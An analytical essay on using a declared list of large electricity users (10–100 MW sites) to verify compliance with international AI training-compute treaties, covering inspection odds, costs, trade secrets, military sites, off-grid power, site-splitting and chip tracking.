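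Inspectors who have the right to visit a site still need to know where it is. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) looks at the four countries where the IAEA investigated secret nuclear facilities: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three, the agency learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence tips. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Almost none of these cases involved a country where the newer inspection rules, known as the Additional Protocol, were in force, so they are weak evidence about how well those rules work.

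The same study finds no known case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under full IAEA safeguards. That is encouraging for declared sites, but it also suggests that cheaters use other sites. If every smelter were on a list, a government planning to break an AI agreement would probably avoid smelters. The list would still be useful for deterring that government from using sites where power is already available.

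A U.S. survey of bitcoin mines shows how a declaration rule can fail. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) ordered miners to report their electricity use, under an emergency procedure that skipped the normal public comment. The Texas Blockchain Council and the mining company Riot sued, and a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. On March 1 the EIA agreed to drop it, destroy the answers it had received and start again with a public comment period. The court never decided whether the agency could run such a survey after following the normal steps.

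The Texas register of large Bitcoin mines and the federal survey each cover only one use of electricity. A rule for all large users would be harder to attack as unfair to one industry, but it would give many more industries a reason to object.

The European Union's data center reporting rule also depends on what the owner says the building is. It exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, and lets operators withhold business secrets from what they publish. The same law requires any company that uses more than 85 terajoules of energy a year, equal to a constant 2.7 MW, to run a formal energy management system, whatever the energy is for. This requirement applies to whole companies and is meant to save energy, so it doesn't identify individual large sites.

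China comes closest to having the list. Its energy conservation law requires organizations that use at least the equivalent of 10,000 tonnes of coal a year, called "key energy-using units", to report their energy use annually. The government has also been connecting them to an online monitoring system. At China's standard conversion rate, a site that used only electricity would reach the threshold at about 81 million kWh a year, or a constant 9.3 MW.

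So Chinese officials have something very like a list of large electricity users, with a 10 MW threshold, that applies whatever the power is for. Foreign inspectors would still need access to it and the right to check its entries. They shouldn't rely on the entries alone, because city officials in Fuzhou deliberately reclassified the mine's electricity use.

A public list of large electricity users would be new in the United States, but Americans already accept a comparable list of large producers. The EIA's annual survey records the owner and location of nearly every grid-connected power plant of 1 MW or more.

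### How many sites would be on it?

There doesn't seem to be a world count of sites by electrical load, so any answer is a rough estimate. American industry uses about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year and data centers perhaps another 250 TWh. Suppose half of that goes to sites between 10 and 1,000 MW, which would be an average of about 71,000 MW. Suppose also that the number of sites falls in proportion to their size, so that ten times as many exceed 10 MW as exceed 100 MW. Then:

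sites above 10 MW = 71,000 / (10 × ln(1,000 / 10)) = about 1,500

The logarithm comes from adding the power of all sites between the two sizes. The same method gives about 14,000 sites worldwide, if industry and data centers together use 11,500 TWh a year.

| Threshold | US sites | Sites worldwide | Visits a year worldwide, at 20% | Largest 90-day training run just under the threshold, with B200s |
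|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1,500 | 14,000 | 2,800 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations |
| 50 MW | 300 | 2,800 | 560 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 MW | 150 | 1,400 | 280 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

If the large sites' share of the electricity were a third or two-thirds instead of half, all the site counts would be a third lower or higher. The American figure for 100 MW is probably too low. The Bitcoin mines in the EIA's 2024 count averaged about 100 MW, and AI companies have built many larger sites since, so the real number may be a few hundred. The rule should apply to the maximum a site may draw, which would also raise the counts because many sites have more capacity than they use.

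The Chinese figures offer a partial check on the estimate of 14,000 users worldwide. In 2010, about 17,000 Chinese organizations were in the government's energy-saving program for key users. The program counted coal and other fuels as well as electricity, and it included some organizations that used only half as much energy, so the number drawing 10 MW of electricity must have been considerably smaller. The worldwide estimate is therefore plausible, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

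The right power threshold for declaration depends on what the agreement bans. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap training runs, at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Completing 10²⁷ operations in 90 days would take about 370 MW with B200 chips, so a list of sites using 100 MW or more would include any single site capable of this. Completing 10²⁴ operations in the same time would take less than half a megawatt. No practical list of power users could enforce that limit at small sites, and the draft treaty that proposes it relies mainly on oversight of chips instead.

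A threshold of 10 MW looks like a reasonable compromise. The list would then include any single site big enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations, even if chips became about three times as efficient as the B200. With a 50 MW threshold, an unlisted site could already exceed 10²⁶ operations.

### What random visits would find

If inspectors visit a random 20% of the listed sites each year, any given site has an 80% chance of being missed in one year. The chance that they visit it at least once in three years is:

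1 − 0.8³ = 1 − 0.512 = 49%

A government hiding one AI cluster at a declared smelter would therefore have about an even chance of avoiding a visit for three years. This assumes that inspectors would recognize the computers, and that they choose sites each year regardless of where they have been before. If they never returned to a site until they had visited all the others, the chance of a visit would rise to 60% in three years and 100% in five, but an owner who had just been visited would know that inspectors wouldn't be back for a while.

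Inspections are much less likely to catch one short training run, since the chance of a visit over 90 days is only about 5%. The chips and cooling equipment would normally stay in place for years, so an inspector could still find them after the run, though perhaps too late to stop the model from being used.

Hiding computers at several listed sites is riskier than hiding them at one. If a government used five, inspectors would have a 96% chance of visiting at least one of them in three years (1 − 0.512⁵). To have a 90% chance of visiting any particular site in three years, inspectors would have to visit 54% of the list every year.

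Inspectors could do better by choosing some sites because they look unusual. Suppose 300 of the 1,500 American sites do, such as a smelter that receives little alumina or a steel mill whose power use stays steady. Visiting a random half of those each year would take 150 inspections and give an 88% chance of reaching any given one within three years. Visiting a random 20% of the whole list each year would take twice as many inspections. Choosing sites this way works only if the hidden site is among the 300, so some visits should still be chosen at random from the whole list.

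### Cost

A 100 MW threshold would mean 280 visits a year worldwide, close to the 241 industry inspections that the chemical weapons organization used to carry out annually. A 10 MW threshold would mean 2,800 visits, more than ten times the organization's total. Wasil and colleagues note that the New START nuclear treaty allowed only 18 inspections a year, though those involved counting warheads, which is far more delicate than checking a paper mill for server racks.

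If a team of four can visit 40 sites a year, 2,800 visits a year would need 70 teams, or 280 inspectors. Even at $100,000 a visit, the program would cost $280 million a year, about 2.5% of the $11 billion it would cost to build and equip one 400 MW AI data center. Companies would have little work to do for the declaration itself, because the utility already has the address, the contract and the meter readings. Governments would still need domestic laws to make private companies admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite the law that the United States passed in 1998 for the chemical weapons treaty.

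### Trade secrets and military sites

Companies would worry that inspections would reveal how they work, and this objection has stopped an agreement before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a plan to verify the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest computing clusters and designing the visits to protect secrets.

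A use-neutral list goes against the first part of that advice, because it would send inspectors to thousands of places that have nothing to do with AI. But inspectors would need to learn much less at those places. At a smelter, they would have to find out whether the building contains rows of servers, not what alloy the company makes or how it runs its cells. The owner could cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors could confirm that it wasn't used for computing. Inspecting a data center is more intrusive when it involves finding out what the chips are doing. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make it possible to find this out without exposing company or state secrets.

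Inspectors would find it harder to quickly rule out a large data center inside an ordinary factory. At the density Koopmanschap and Barten use, the 40 MW of computers in the shared-supply example could fit in about 8,000 square meters, and a smelter may have many buildings that size. Inspectors would need the right to see all of them. They could also ask for floor plans and compare them with the buildings, as the IAEA does to check for hidden rooms.

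A list of the places that use the most power would also help a saboteur, so it should be confidential, though that would make it less useful to outside researchers. States have exchanged more sensitive lists. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified document.

Military bases and intelligence agencies are the most serious difficulty. Scher and Thiergart point out that even a list limited to data centers above 5 MW might include buildings that run a government's classified networks, which it would be reluctant to let foreigners visit. A full exemption would let a government hide a data center at a military site. A partial one could require it to declare the site's location and power use but not to allow visits, so other countries would have to watch from outside. Harack and colleagues also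 recommend keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites when possible. That would make a large unexplained load at a base more suspicious, but neither measure would give as much confidence as a visit.

### Power that doesn't come from the grid, and sites that split up

A site with its own generators might draw little from the grid, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. The list should therefore count all the power a site can use, including what it can generate. For example, Core Scientific plans to supply its Pecos campus with up to 900 MW that doesn't pass through the utility's meter, and a rule based only on the grid connection would miss most of the campus's supply.

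Even if the rule covers generators, a government may not declare them. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, with electrical outputs from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds, and think a state could probably set up hundreds of megawatts covertly, though not easily. A site that neither its owner nor its government reports won't be on the list, so observers would have to look for its power plant, fuel deliveries and heat. But such a site lacks the advantages of an old smelter, which already has the power and an explanation for it.

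An owner might also divide a large site among several customers, each just below the threshold. The rule can deal with this by adding together all the demand behind the same substation or under the same ownership, much as the draft treaty counts together chips that are in the same place or work on the same job.

Spreading the computers across the country is harder to stop. Scher and Thiergart imagine a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. They think a state that wanted to cheat could easily afford this, even if it cost 30% more. Each site would need only about 6 MW, so none would appear on a list with a 10 MW threshold unless it was inside a larger plant. Lowering the threshold to 5 MW would catch them but roughly double the number of entries, to about 28,000 worldwide.

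### Would tracking chips make the list unnecessary?

It may eventually make sense to require every large electricity user to declare itself, but Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips because those are what an AI agreement limits. They argue that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips fairly easily once it had them, and that inspecting every data center would waste effort because most don't hold AI chips. Smelters and paper mills are even less likely to hold any. The chip supply chain is also much narrower than the electricity system, since fewer than 20 factories can make the necessary chips. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data center construction, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

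This argument is strong for new chips but weaker for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain untraced. At about 1 kW each, a million H100s would need roughly 1,000 MW, two and a half times as much as a 400 MW smelter. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

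Power is a useful check on those chips because even someone who bought them through a smuggler years ago, and may have left no sales records, still needs electricity to run them. A few thousand chips could go almost anywhere, but a hundred thousand in one place would need well over 100 MW, and only a few thousand sites in the world have that much.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. The list would therefore matter most in the first few years, while old chips still worked and were good enough to be dangerous. Before signing anything, governments could ask their utilities to compile the entries. The 120 days that the draft treaty allows for registering chips should be enough time to exchange those entries.
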